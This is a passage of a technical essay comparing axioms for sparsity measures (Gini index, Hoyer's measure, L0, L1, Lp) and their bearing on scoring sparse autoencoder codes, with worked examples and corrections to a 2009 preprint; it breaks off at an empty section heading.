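# Axiomatic comparison of sparsity measures, and what it implies for sparse autoencoder codes

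## Sparsity measures and the origin of the comparison

A sparsity measure is a formula that takes a vector (a list of numbers) and returns one number for how concentrated the vector's total magnitude is in a few of its entries. Signal processing researchers use many such formulas, which often disagree about which of two vectors is sparser. To address this disagreement, *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2009) lists six properties that a sparsity measure should have and checks which of the common formulas have them. Four of the six come from the economics of income inequality. The comparison is now also relevant to sparse autoencoders, which researchers in a newer field train to study what goes on inside neural networks. These autoencoders are designed to produce sparse vectors, and researchers mostly score them with the simplest sparsity measure, a count of the nonzero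 entries.

### One signal, two representations

The four-sample signal (3, 5, 3, 5) has no zero entries. It equals four times the flat pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) minus the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1). Any four-sample signal can be written as a weighted sum of these two patterns and two others, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1). For this signal, the weights are (4, −1, 0, 0).

Both lists carry the same information, but the second is sparse because half of its entries are zero and a single entry holds most of the magnitude. A sparse representation takes little space to store, and it loses accuracy gradually as small entries are dropped. Dropping the −1 here leaves (4, 4, 4, 4), which is off by one at each sample.

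The magnitude of an entry is its absolute value. For a vector whose entries have magnitudes 4, 1, 0 and 0, the L1 norm is the sum of the magnitudes, 5. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, √17, or about 4.12. The vector's length, N, is 4. The number of nonzero entries, called L0 or k, is 2, so the density k/N is one half. Two shares measure how much an entry contributes to the vector. Its amplitude share is its magnitude divided by the L1 norm, and its energy share is its square divided by the sum of all squares. Engineers call squared magnitude "energy".

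| Entry | Magnitude | Amplitude share | Energy share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) defines a sparse vector as one with most of its energy in few coefficients, and Hurley and Rickard describe the intuition in nearly the same terms. However, several common measures, including the L1 norm, use amplitudes. A vector looks more concentrated by energy than by amplitude because squaring gives more weight to large entries.

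Measured signals have hardly any zeros to count. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) gives this as the reason researchers turned to relaxed measures, which can take fractional values. A little noise might turn the weights above into (4.02, −0.99, 0.01, −0.02), which doubles the count of nonzero entries from 2 to 4 but leaves the largest entry's energy share at 0.94. One old remedy is to count only the entries above some threshold, but someone has to choose that threshold.

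### Conventions behind every measure

In the comparison, a higher score means a sparser vector. L0 and the L1 norm both increase as more of a vector's entries become nonzero, so they need a minus sign before they can be tested. Pastor and colleagues remark in a footnote that L0 and L1 measure non-sparsity, and that the customary notation had misled earlier researchers into treating L0 itself as a sparsity function. The preprint of the 2009 article avoids the minus sign for L0 by counting zeros instead of nonzeros. Both methods rank vectors of equal length the same way, but their rankings can differ when the length changes, as it does in two of the six properties.

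All of the measures also depend only on the magnitudes of the entries, and reordering the entries doesn't change the score. Pastor and colleagues state the second property as an axiom called symmetry. Together, the two properties mean that (4, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 4) must get the same score.

The drawback is that a sparsity measure does not depend on which entries are large. Suppose one representation uses the same two entries for every signal and another uses a different pair each time. They get equal scores when each vector is scored separately, even though the first hardly uses its other entries.

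### Why source separation needs a number

The people who most wanted a good measure were working on blind source separation, the problem of recovering individual voices from recordings in which they overlap. In 2006 Rickard, in *Sparse Sources Are Separated Sources*, set out why. The recordings are an unknown mixture of unknown sources, plus noise. With fewer microphones than speakers, infinitely many combinations of sources fit the recordings. A common way to choose among them is to minimise a sum of two terms:

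misfit to the recordings + λ × (penalty on sources that are not sparse)

The engineer sets the weight λ. The formula in the second term determines which solution is chosen, so a poor sparsity measure yields poor estimates of the voices.

Rickard went on to argue that sparsity is a proxy for disjointness, which is the property that separation requires. Speakers are disjoint when at most one of them is active in any slot of time and frequency. Sparsity helps because sparse sources that are active independently rarely overlap. If each of two voices fills 5% of the slots at random, both are active in only 0.25% of them.

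He then checked which measures track disjointness in practice. He mixed randomly chosen recordings from TIMIT, a standard collection of spoken sentences, in twos, threes and fours. He then split the mixtures into windows of 1 to 32,768 samples and analysed the frequencies in each window. For each window length, he computed how well an ideal mask, which keeps only the time-frequency slots where the wanted voice dominates, would separate that voice from the others. Separation worked best with windows of 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds.

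A useful sparsity measure should have shown the speech to be sparsest at about the same window length. Of the eleven he tried, only two did so, kurtosis, which responds to a few very large entries, and the Gini index, which was borrowed from the study of wealth. The speech was sparsest at windows of 2 or 4 samples according to L0 and three others, and at windows of 4,096 to 16,384 samples according to the L1 norm and four others.

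This comparison uses one dataset and one task, and the paper calls the Gini index its favourite before presenting the results. L0 was probably also at a disadvantage, since the frequency analysis of real speech leaves almost no exact zeros to count. Still, the best window size differed by a factor of a thousand or more depending on the measure, which is hard to attribute to noise.

### Sparse autoencoders

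Sparse autoencoders are used for a similar problem, with the inside of a neural network in place of the microphones. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it holds a vector of activations for each token. The vector typically contains thousands of numbers, and people can rarely interpret them individually. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second and much smaller network, to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, hoping that each direction will correspond to something recognisable.

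The first half of this second network, the encoder, multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a constant, and sets to zero whatever comes out negative (some versions keep only a fixed number of the largest values). The result is the code. Each entry of the code is a latent, and each latent has its own decoder direction, a vector as long as the original activation vector. The decoder multiplies every direction by the value of its latent and adds up the results:

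reconstruction = constant + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_N d_N

where z₁ to z_N are the latents and d₁ to d_N their directions. N is the dictionary size. It usually exceeds the length of the activation vector many times over and can run from thousands into the millions, while only some tens or hundreds of latents are nonzero on a typical token. The classic training objective has the same shape as the one in source separation: reconstruction error plus λ times a sparsity penalty, with the L1 norm of the code as the penalty.

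To compare designs, researchers train each one several times at different sparsity levels. They then plot how accurately each trained autoencoder reconstructs the activations against the mean L0 of its codes over many tokens. A design counts as better if it reconstructs more accurately at the same mean L0.

The usual complaint about L0 is weaker here because the encoder produces exact zeros, so the count is well defined. But L0 doesn't measure how large the active latents are. The codes (4, 1, 0, 0) and (2.5, 2.5, 0, 0) both have an L0 of 2 and an L1 norm of 5, yet one latent holds 94% of the energy in the first code, while two latents share it equally in the second. Anyone who thinks the first code is sparser needs a different measure and a reason for choosing it.

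### From incomes to signals

Such grounds first appeared in economics. The British economist Hugh Dalton wanted to measure inequality because it reduces total welfare. If an extra pound does less good the richer its owner is, then a given total income does the most good when everyone has the same amount. Dalton (1920), in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, defined inequality as the welfare that an equal distribution would produce, divided by the welfare that the actual distribution produces. Calculating this requires knowing exactly how income turns into welfare, which nobody knew. So he instead tested the existing measures against general principles that any plausible measure should respect.

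He began with the principle of transfers. Moving income from a richer person to a poorer one lowers inequality, provided that the transfer does not more than reverse their positions. This already disposed of some popular statistics. The mean deviation, the average distance from the mean income, does not change when money passes between two people who are both above the mean and stay there. Three further principles covered changes in total income and in population:

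- Raising all incomes by the same proportion lowers inequality.
- Raising all incomes by the same amount lowers inequality.
- Multiplying the number of people at every income level by the same factor leaves inequality unchanged.

Most of this carries over directly when entries replace people, magnitude replaces income and sparsity replaces inequality. The transfer becomes the Robin Hood property, the equal addition becomes Rising Tide, and the enlarged population becomes Cloning.

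Dalton's principle of proportionate additions does not carry over to sparsity measures. The modern property, Scaling, requires that multiplying every entry by the same positive number leave the score unchanged, a view Dalton expressly rejected for incomes. He had no general proof that raising all incomes by the same proportion reduces inequality, but he worked through two special cases. In one, welfare grows with the logarithm of income, and inequality is the logarithm of the arithmetic mean divided by the logarithm of the geometric mean. For incomes of 10 and 1,000, the ratio is about 1.35, and multiplying both incomes by ten lowers it to about 1.23. None of the seven measures in his table fell under proportionate additions, since the absolute measures rose and the relative ones did not change.

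Later authors tend to understate this change. Pastor and colleagues credit Scaling to Dalton, although their heading calls it his "modified" second law, a label Rickard had used before them. The modification reverses Dalton's law, but the reversed version is probably right for signals, because turning up the volume of a recording looks much more like a change of unit than like a rise in living standards. Dalton himself accepted that a change of unit, such as counting British incomes in shillings instead of pounds, does not make incomes more equal.

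The remaining two properties date from 2004, when Scott Rickard and M. Fallon presented a conference paper that used the Gini index to find which of two representations of speech is sparser. The property called Bill Gates requires sparsity to rise as a single entry becomes extremely large, and Babies requires it to rise when zeros are added. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) traces the six properties to the same sources and applies them to measures of how evenly an algorithm treats different groups of people, a use close to the original one.

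### Three versions of one paper

The comparison of sparsity measures against all six properties appears in a workshop paper, a preprint and a journal article, and their results are not identical. According to the abstract of the workshop paper, *Comparing measures of sparsity* (2008), only the Gini index satisfies all six.

The preprint is much fuller. It tests fifteen measures and backs each verdict with a proof or a counterexample, except where it treats the verdict as obvious. The counterexamples are small. The main one for Robin Hood is the pair (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4), where one unit has passed from the richest entry to a poorer one. The L1 norm fails because it is 9 for both. Again, only the Gini index satisfies every criterion. Hoyer's measure, a rescaled ratio of the L1 and L2 norms, comes second and fails only Cloning, which the preprint describes as arguable for some applications.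 The preprint rates the two measures as equally good when the number of entries is fixed, as it is for any one sparse autoencoder.

The paper also reports two numerical experiments. In the first, the authors drew increasingly large sets of numbers from the same distribution, reasoning that the score should settle as the set grows. It did for kurtosis, Hoyer's measure and the Gini index, but not for the other twelve measures. In the second, they filled a vector of fixed length with ones and zeros and raised the proportion of zeros. All the measures except one, a version of Shannon entropy, rose in some form, though kurtosis barely changed until the vector was already quite sparse.

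The journal article appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in October 2009. According to its abstract, two measures satisfy all six properties: the Gini index and the pq-mean, a ratio of two generalised averages, with p at most 1 and q above 1. The pq-mean is not among the fifteen measures in the preprint, so the authors changed the comparison before publishing it, and they may have made other corrections. A wrong proof or doubtful verdict in the preprint therefore can't be attributed to the journal article without checking its text.

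## The six properties and how they depend on one another

S(c) is the score of a vector c whose entries, c₁ to c_N, are magnitudes. A higher score means a sparser vector. Each property requires the score to rise, fall or stay the same when the vector is changed in a particular way. The table applies all six properties to (0, 1, 3, 5), the vector used in most of the counterexamples in Hurley and Rickard's preprint.

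| Property | Change to (0, 1, 3, 5) | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | move 1 from the 5 to the 1 | (0, 2, 3, 4) | falls |
| Scaling | double every entry | (0, 2, 6, 10) | stays the same |
| Rising Tide | add 1 to every entry | (1, 2, 4, 6) | falls |
| Bill Gates | enlarge the 5 to 20 | (0, 1, 3, 20) | rises |
| Cloning | append a copy of the vector | (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5) | stays the same |
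| Babies | append a zero | (0, 0, 1, 3, 5) | rises |

Together, Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning imply the other three properties: Rising Tide, Bill Gates and Babies. The preprint gives proofs only for Bill Gates and Babies, and the proof for Babies has a gap.

### Changes that keep the length

Robin Hood moves an amount α from a larger entry to a smaller one:

S(…, cᵢ − α, …, cⱼ + α, …) < S(c) whenever cᵢ > cⱼ and 0 < α < (cᵢ − cⱼ)/2

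The limit on α ensures that the richer person is still richer after the transfer. In the example, the gap between 5 and 1 is 4, so α must be less than half the gap, which is 2. For a signal, the property means that the score falls when magnitude moves from a larger entry to a smaller one.

Hurley and Rickard use wealth and energy interchangeably in their explanations, but α in the formula is an amount of magnitude. The transfer from (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) keeps the L1 norm at 9 and lowers the sum of squares from 35 to 29. A property based on moving energy, with the sum of squares fixed, would be different. Kurtosis, for instance, satisfies that property but not the one based on magnitude.

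Scaling is the simplest of the six:

S(αc) = S(c) for every α > 0

A scale-invariant measure depends only on each entry's share of the total amplitude. It gives (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 6, 10) the same value because the shares in both are about (0, 0.11, 0.33, 0.56). Similarly, making everyone ten times richer doesn't change their relative wealth, and changing a recording's volume doesn't change its measured sparsity.

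Rising Tide adds the same amount to every entry:

S(c₁ + α, …, c_N + α) < S(c) for every α > 0

If everyone receives a trillion dollars, the earlier differences in wealth hardly matter. Similarly, adding the same positive constant to every magnitude in a signal makes it less sparse, because the peaks stand out less. The largest entry of (0, 1, 3, 5) holds 56% of the total, but only 46% after 1 is added to every entry. Hurley and Rickard use the example of (1, 3, 5) and (1.5, 3.5, 5.5). Their definition is correct, but their table reverses the inequality and shows the second vector as the sparser one.

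Bill Gates concerns a single entry that keeps growing:

for every i there is some β > 0 such that, for every α > 0,
S(…, cᵢ + β + α, …) > S(…, cᵢ + β, …)

The β is needed because enlarging a small entry at first makes the entries more equal. Raising the 1 in (0, 1, 3, 5) to 2 gives (0, 2, 3, 5), which any measure that satisfies Robin Hood and Scaling must score lower. Further growth has to raise the score only once the entry is far enough ahead of the others. In a signal, this corresponds to a single peak that grows until everything else is negligible.

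The verbal version in the preprint is stronger than the formula. In the verbal version, the distribution becomes as sparse as possible when one person becomes infinitely wealthy. The formula only requires the score to keep rising, so the score could approach a limit below the maximum. Since β can be as large as necessary, comparing (0, 1, 3, 5) with (0, 1, 3, 20) can't refute the property on its own. A measure could fall as the last entry grows from 5 to 20 and still rise for all larger values.

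### Changes that add entries

Cloning combines a vector with exact copies of itself:

S(c) = S(c, c) = S(c, c, c) = …

Merging a population with an identical one doesn't change wealth inequality. For signals, Hurley and Rickard justify the property with the reasoning behind their first experiment, that the score should converge as a sample grows. They also quote a 1986 textbook, according to which the measure should be a function of the sample distribution, so that it depends only on the fraction of entries at each magnitude. Pastor and colleagues interpret the property in terms of efficiency, since (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) both need half of their entries for an exact representation.

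The preprint's numerical example of Cloning is wrong. It compares (0, 1, 3, 5) with (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5), in which the 3 and the 5 appear only once. Hurley and Rickard use this pair as the counterexample for all thirteen measures they mark as failing Cloning. But the Gini index, which has the property, also differs between the two vectors (0.47 and 0.57). The pair therefore can't show that a measure lacks Cloning, and checking those thirteen results requires a pair in which the second vector repeats every entry of the first equally often.

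Babies appends a zero:

S(c, 0) > S(c)

Newborn children own nothing, so when they join a population, the same wealth belongs to a smaller fraction of it. In a signal, the added zeros are silent slots or coefficients that the representation does not use. The preprint's example appends two zeros, which is the same as adding one zero twice.

### From Robin Hood and Scaling to Bill Gates

The proof runs Robin Hood backwards. If moving magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers the score, then moving it from a smaller entry to a larger one raises the score. Hurley and Rickard take the same fraction Δ of every entry except the largest and add it all to the largest. With Δ = 5/8, the example becomes

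(0, 1, 3, 5) → (0, 0.375, 1.125, 7.5)

and its score has risen. Dividing every entry by 1 − Δ, which is 3/8, restores the small entries to their old values:

(0, 0.375, 1.125, 7.5) → (0, 1, 3, 20)

Under Scaling, the division does not change the score. Overall, the largest entry has grown, the others are the same, and the score is higher.

In general, the largest entry grows by Δ/(1 − Δ) times the sum of all the entries, here 5/3 × 9 = 15. As Δ goes from 0 towards 1, this increase takes every positive value, as the definition requires. If the growing entry is not the largest to begin with, adding a large enough β first makes it the largest.

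The stronger verbal version also requires the score to be continuous, meaning that small changes in the vector cause only small changes in the score. By Scaling, (0, 1, 3, T) has the same score as (0, 1/T, 3/T, 1). As T grows, this vector approaches the one-hot vector (0, 0, 0, 1), so its score must approach the one-hot score. No vector of that length scores higher, because gathering all of a vector's magnitude into one entry reverses Robin Hood transfers, which lower the score.

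### Adding Cloning gives Babies

For a vector of length N, the second proof starts from N + 1 copies. With (0, 1, 3, 5) it goes as follows:

1. Make five copies, twenty entries in all. By Cloning, the score stays the same.
2. Take the fifth copy apart and divide each of its entries equally among the four matching entries in the other copies. Every 5 in those copies becomes 6.25, every 3 becomes 3.75 and every 1 becomes 1.25, while the fifth copy now consists of four zeros. This is Robin Hood in reverse, so the score rises.
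3. Multiply everything by 4/5. The first four copies are (0, 1, 3, 5) again, and by Scaling the score stays the same.
4. Regroup the twenty entries as four copies of (0, 1, 3, 5, 0). By Cloning, they have the same score as one copy.

The score rose in step 2 and did not change otherwise, so (0, 1, 3, 5, 0) scores higher than (0, 1, 3, 5).

The argument has a gap in step 2, where the transfers begin between equal entries. The first transfer might turn a pair of 5s into 6.25 and 3.75. Undoing it moves 1.25 between entries that differ by 2.5, which is exactly half the difference, and the printed definition of Robin Hood covers only transfers of less than half. To see why this restriction matters, suppose a measure scores 2 on every vector whose entries are all equal, and gives every other vector its Gini index, which never exceeds 1. This measure satisfies Scaling and Cloning. It also satisfies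 Robin Hood as printed, because a transfer of less than half the difference never makes all the entries equal. Yet appending a zero to (1, 1) lowers its score from 2 to 0.33.

Including transfers of exactly half the gap fixes the problem, as does assuming continuity. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) includes these transfers in its definition of the economists' transfer principle, and the version in Pastor and colleagues also covers transfers that start from equal entries. Hurley and Rickard probably meant to include the halfway case, since they describe equal wealth as the least sparse distribution, which the odd measure above contradicts.

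### Rising Tide follows as well

The preprint lists Rising Tide as a separate requirement and checks it separately for each measure. This is unnecessary for any measure that has Robin Hood and Scaling. Let m be the mean of the entries. Add α to each entry, then multiply by m/(m + α) to bring the sum back to what it was. Each entry has now become

(1 − t)cᵢ + tm, where t = α/(m + α)

so it has moved a fraction t of the way towards the mean. Entries above the mean have lost magnitude, entries below it have gained, and the losses equal the gains. A series of transfers from above the mean to below it would have had the same effect. No entry crosses the mean, so each of these is a proper Robin Hood transfer and lowers the score.

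Adding 1 to (0, 1, 3, 5) gives (1, 2, 4, 6). Multiplying the original by 13 and the new vector by 9 gives both a sum of 117 and avoids fractions:

(0, 13, 39, 65) and (9, 18, 36, 54)

Three transfers turn one vector into the other: 9 from the 65 to the 0, then 2 from the remaining 56 to the 13, and 3 from the 39 to that same entry, which is now 15. Each transfer is well under half the gap between its two entries, so the argument works even with Robin Hood as printed.

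Pastor and colleagues also derive Rising Tide from other properties, but in more steps. They start from five axioms: continuity, symmetry, Concentration (Robin Hood in reverse), Scaling and Replication (Cloning). From these they derive Babies and Bill Gates, which they call Completeness and Regularity, using the proofs in the preprint. For Rising Tide, which they call homogeneous growth, they first derive quasi-convexity, which means that a mixture of two vectors scores lower than the sparser of the two. Adding a constant to (0, 1, 3, 5) and rescaling amounts to mixing it with the flat vector (1, 1, 1, 1). The flat vector is the least sparse, so the mixture must score lower than (0, 1, 3, 5).

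Quasi-convexity does not follow from continuity, symmetry, Concentration and Scaling. One counterexample, for vectors of three entries, is the measure min(largest amplitude share, 0.9 − 2 × smallest amplitude share) + 0.01 × Gini index, which satisfies all four axioms. It scores both (6, 2, 2) and (5, 5, 0) at about 0.50, but it scores their average, (5.5, 3.5, 1), at about 0.55, which quasi-convexity rules out. The lemma on Rising Tide is still correct, because the argument from transfers proves it without quasi-convexity or continuity.

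Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning therefore carry all six properties, and none of the three is redundant:

- The variance has Robin Hood and Cloning but lacks Scaling. It also lacks Rising Tide, since adding a constant to every entry doesn't change it.
- Hoyer's measure has Robin Hood and Scaling but lacks Cloning.
- The density with a minus sign has Scaling and Cloning but lacks Robin Hood, because most transfers leave the number of nonzero entries as it was.

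The converse implications do not hold. Hoyer's measure has Babies without Cloning, and kurtosis has Rising Tide and Bill Gates without Robin Hood. But the implications do rule out one combination in the preprint's summary table, where Hurley and Rickard mark the ratio of the L2 norm to the L1 norm as having Robin Hood and Scaling but not Rising Tide. No measure can have the first two without the third, and the ratio does have Rising Tide.

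### Majorisation

The Robin Hood property compares vectors that are one transfer apart. Majorisation is an ordering that extends this comparison to any number of transfers. If two vectors have the same length and sum, and each is sorted from largest to smallest, one majorises the other when its running total is at least as large at every position.

| Vector | Largest entry | Two largest | Three largest | All four |
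|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 3, 5) | 5 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| (0, 2, 3, 4) | 4 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| (1, 1, 1, 6) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

Here (0, 1, 3, 5) majorises (0, 2, 3, 4) because a single Robin Hood transfer turns the first into the second. *Duration-Differentiated Services in Electricity* (2014) proves in an appendix that the converse holds for vectors of whole numbers. If one such vector majorises another, some finite series of one-unit Robin Hood transfers turns the first into the second. The Robin Hood property therefore amounts to requiring that S be higher for x than for y whenever x majorises y and the two are not rearrangements of each other. Mathematicians call such a function strictly Schur-convex.

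The ordering is much older than the sparsity literature. *(U,V)-Ordering and a Duality Theorem for Risk Aversion and Lorenz-type Orderings* (2011) credits a 1979 book by Marshall and Olkin with making it prominent. Arnold (2008), in *Majorization*, notes that different fields kept reinventing it under new names, such as the Lorenz ordering in economics. Arnold also wrote the textbook that Hurley and Rickard quote in support of Cloning.

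Scaling and Cloning extend the ordering to vectors with different sums or lengths. Scaling allows a comparison of amplitude shares, and Cloning allows both vectors to be repeated until their lengths match. For example, the preprint misprints a clone of (0, 1, 3, 5) as (0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5). Repeating the original three times and the misprinted vector twice gives twelve entries each, and after rescaling to equal sums, the misprinted vector majorises the other. Any measure with Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning must therefore score the misprinted vector higher than (0, 1, 3, 5), but the preprint's table requires the two scores to be equal.

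However, majorisation leaves many pairs unranked. *Extreme value statistics for majorisation partial orders* (2026) plots one such pair, and the table above contains another. The running total of (1, 1, 1, 6) starts ahead of that of (0, 1, 3, 5), 6 to 5, and then falls behind, 7 to 8. No series of transfers leads from either vector to the other, so the six properties don't settle which is sparser. The Gini index rates (0, 1, 3, 5) as sparser, by 0.47 to 0.42, while Hoyer's measure rates (1, 1, 1, 6) as sparser, by 0.56 to 0.48. The pq-mean with p = 1 and q = 2 agrees with Hoyer's measure, so it disagrees with the Gini index even though both have all six properties.

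### Edge cases

Rising Tide and Scaling contradict each other on vectors whose entries are all equal. Adding 1 to every entry of (2, 2, 2, 2) gives (3, 3, 3, 3), which is the original multiplied by 1.5. Rising Tide requires the score to fall, but Scaling requires it to stay the same. Hurley and Rickard therefore exempt these vectors from Rising Tide. They add that such vectors are already the least sparse, so their score cannot fall.

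A similar conflict arises at the other extreme, for one-hot vectors. Enlarging the 5 in (0, 0, 0, 5) to 20 multiplies the whole vector by 4, so Scaling requires an equal score while Bill Gates requires a higher one, and no choice of β avoids the conflict. The proof of Bill Gates also fails here, because the other entries are all zero and there is nothing to take from them. The preprint has no exemption for this case apart from a general note about ignoring trivial cases. Read literally, it lists properties that no measure can satisfy together. The later paper *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* proves that a rescaled pq-mean gives all one-hot vectors of the same length the same score, whatever the size of the nonzero entry, and that only vectors with equal entries reach the minimum.

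The Bill Gates property fails only when every entry other than the growing one is zero. In (0, 0, 0, 5), it fails for the 5 but still holds for each zero, because a zero raised past 5 can keep growing relative to the 5.

This also exempts the vector of zeros, which causes problems for other properties. Appending a zero to (0, 0) gives (0, 0, 0). By Cloning, both have the same score as six zeros, but Babies requires the longer one to score higher. Hurley and Rickard restrict Babies to populations with some wealth when they describe it in words, but not in their formula. Pastor and colleagues point out that no value at (0, 0) can make the measure continuous there. Under Scaling, the scores of (ε, ε) and (ε, 0) stay fixed and different as ε shrinks to 0, because the first vector remains as flat as possible and the second remains one-hot. They leave their own family of measures undefined at (0,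 0), whereas L0 with a minus sign gives that vector the highest possible score.

### Strict and weak inequalities

The preprint uses strict inequalities, so a measure fails if its score stays the same when it should fall. L0 fails Robin Hood for this reason, since a transfer that changes (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) leaves the number of zeros at one. Under a weak reading, which only forbids a change in the wrong direction, L0 would pass, because a transfer can reduce the number of zeros but never increase it.

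Pastor and colleagues count L0 as satisfying Concentration. Their table of axioms states Concentration with a strict inequality, but their proofs for L0 and for max-sparsity, a measure based on the largest entry, establish only a weak one. Yet they fail the L1 norm, which a transfer never changes. In practice, they seem to require that the score never move the wrong way and that it move the right way at least sometimes. That standard is defensible, but it differs from the one in their table, and the difference makes their ticks and crosses hard to compare with those in the preprint.

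The choice of test vector matters for the same reason. Hurley and Rickard test Rising Tide on (1, 3, 5), which contains no zeros, so the count of zeros doesn't change when they add 0.5 to each entry. On (0, 1, 3, 5), the count would have dropped from 1 to 0, as the property requires. L0 still fails under the strict reading, because the property must hold for every vector. But L0 responds correctly whenever a vector contains a zero, as a sparse autoencoder's code nearly always does.

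Weak inequalities would remove the edge cases, because a score could then stay the same when a one-hot vector grows. The derivations above would still work, with "does not fall" in place of "rises", but the properties would no longer exclude useless measures. Yaish and colleagues show this in a study of economies in which people can hide wealth by splitting it among false names. They find that no measure immune to such splitting satisfies the strict transfer principle, while every immune measure satisfies the weak one. If an immune measure must also have Scaling or Cloning, it has to give every population the same score. For example, a measure that always returns 0 satisfies Scaling, Cloning and the weak forms of the other four properties, but it cannot distinguish a sparse vector from a dense one. At least one inequality therefore has to be strict, and Robin Hood is the natural choice because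 its strict form implies the strict forms of Rising Tide, Bill Gates and Babies.

### The doubtful case for Cloning

Cloning has the weakest support of the three properties that imply the rest. Hurley and Rickard call it "somewhat controversial" when they introduce it, and they concede that it is arguable for some applications. Only two of their fifteen measures satisfy it.

The property requires a vector and its clone to have exactly equal scores, but their argument from sampling only supports requiring a score to settle as the sample grows. Hoyer's measure settles without giving a vector and its clone exactly equal scores. A score can also settle without being informative. Kurtosis settles in their experiment, but as they define it, it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows for practically any distribution, so the limit carries no information.

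Users of a sparsity measure have to decide whether sparsity is relative to vector length or absolute mainly when they compare vectors of different lengths. Cloning and Babies only make comparisons of this kind, and Robin Hood and Scaling are enough for the other properties. Pastor and colleagues treat sparsity as relative, so (1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) are equally sparse. They contrast it with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, which two customary axioms treat as absolute. Under these axioms, adding an impossible outcome leaves entropy unchanged, and a uniform distribution over more outcomes has more entropy.

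A sparsity measure that behaves like entropy may well suit someone whose storage or reading time grows with the number of active entries. For them, (1, 1, 0, 0) takes twice as much storage or time as (1, 0), and further zeros add nothing. Such a measure can satisfy Robin Hood and Scaling, but not Cloning as well, because the three together imply Babies, which requires every appended zero to raise the score.

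## Counting and summing measures: L0, L1 and Lp

The simplest sparsity measures apply one function to every magnitude and add up the results. L0 adds 1 for each nonzero entry. L1 adds the magnitude itself, and the Lp quasi-norms add the magnitude raised to a power p:

Lp(c) = (c₁^p + c₂^p + … + c_N^p)^(1/p), with 0 < p < 1

L0, L1 and Lp all take a minus sign when used as sparsity scores. The Robin Hood transfer from (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4) leaves L0 at 3 and L1 at 9, but it raises Lp with p = 1/2 from about 24.7 to 26.5, so its score falls.

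The table shows which axioms each measure satisfies under strict inequalities. It includes two smooth substitutes, tanh and log. Several measures appear in more than one form because dividing by N changes which axioms they satisfy.

| Score | Robin Hood | Scaling | Rising Tide | Cloning | Bill Gates | Babies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of zeros | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| −k | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
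| −k/N (density) | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| number of entries at or below ε | no | no | no | no | no | yes |
| −L1 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| −L1/N | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| −Lp | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| −Lp/N^(1/p) | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| −tanh sum, b ≤ 1 | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| −log sum | no | no | yes | no | no | no |

### Three forms of L0

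L0 has three forms. The preprint counts zeros, sparse autoencoder researchers report k, and Pastor and colleagues score the negated density. These forms rank vectors differently only when the vectors differ in length.

| Score | (0, 1, 3, 5) | every entry doubled | copy appended | zero appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number of zeros | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −k | −3 | −3 | −6 | −3 |
| −k/N | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −0.60 |
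| required | | same | same | higher |

Pastor and colleagues present their tick for Cloning as a correction of the earlier verdict, but each verdict is right for its own formula. The choice of formula matters when comparing autoencoders with different dictionary sizes. If one has 16,384 latents, another has 65,536, and both average 50 active latents per token, their codes are equally sparse under −k, but the larger dictionary's codes are sparser under the other two forms.

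All three forms fail Robin Hood, because most transfers don't change the count. They fail Rising Tide, because adding a constant to every entry doesn't change the count when the vector has no zeros. They also fail Bill Gates, because an entry that grows from 5 to 20 was already counted.

*A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* adds continuity to the requirements, and L0 fails this too. Changing (1, 0.001) to (1, 0) lowers the number of nonzero entries from 2 to 1. Pastor and colleagues mark L0 as continuous, and the only reason they give is that the Lp norms are continuous. This is a mistake, because L0 is not one of those norms.

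### L0 with a threshold

The preprint's thresholded version of L0 counts the entries with magnitude at or below ε. L0 loses the Scaling property with this threshold, because ε stays fixed when the entries are rescaled. With ε = 1.5, the count for (0, 1, 3, 5) is two. Doubling every entry lowers the count to one, and dividing every entry by ten raises it to four. Setting the threshold at a fraction of the largest entry would restore Scaling, but someone would still have to choose the fraction.

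The threshold also makes Robin Hood failures worse. For the transfer from (0, 1, 3, 5) to (0, 2, 3, 4), the outcome depends on ε:

- At ε = 0.5, three entries exceed the threshold before and after, so the score doesn't change.
- At ε = 1.5, the number above the threshold rises from two to three, and the score falls as it should.
- At ε = 4.5, the number drops from one to none, and the score rises.

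Plain L0 never moves in the wrong direction under a transfer, but the thresholded version can. Like plain L0, the thresholded version is discontinuous, with its jump at ε instead of 0.

Some sparse autoencoders apply thresholds of their own before the code is scored. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the JumpReLU design, in which each latent has a learned threshold. The encoder sets the latent to zero if its computed value is below that threshold and otherwise passes the value on unchanged. L0 then counts exact zeros, so doubling every value in the finished code does not change the count.

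### L1 and loudness

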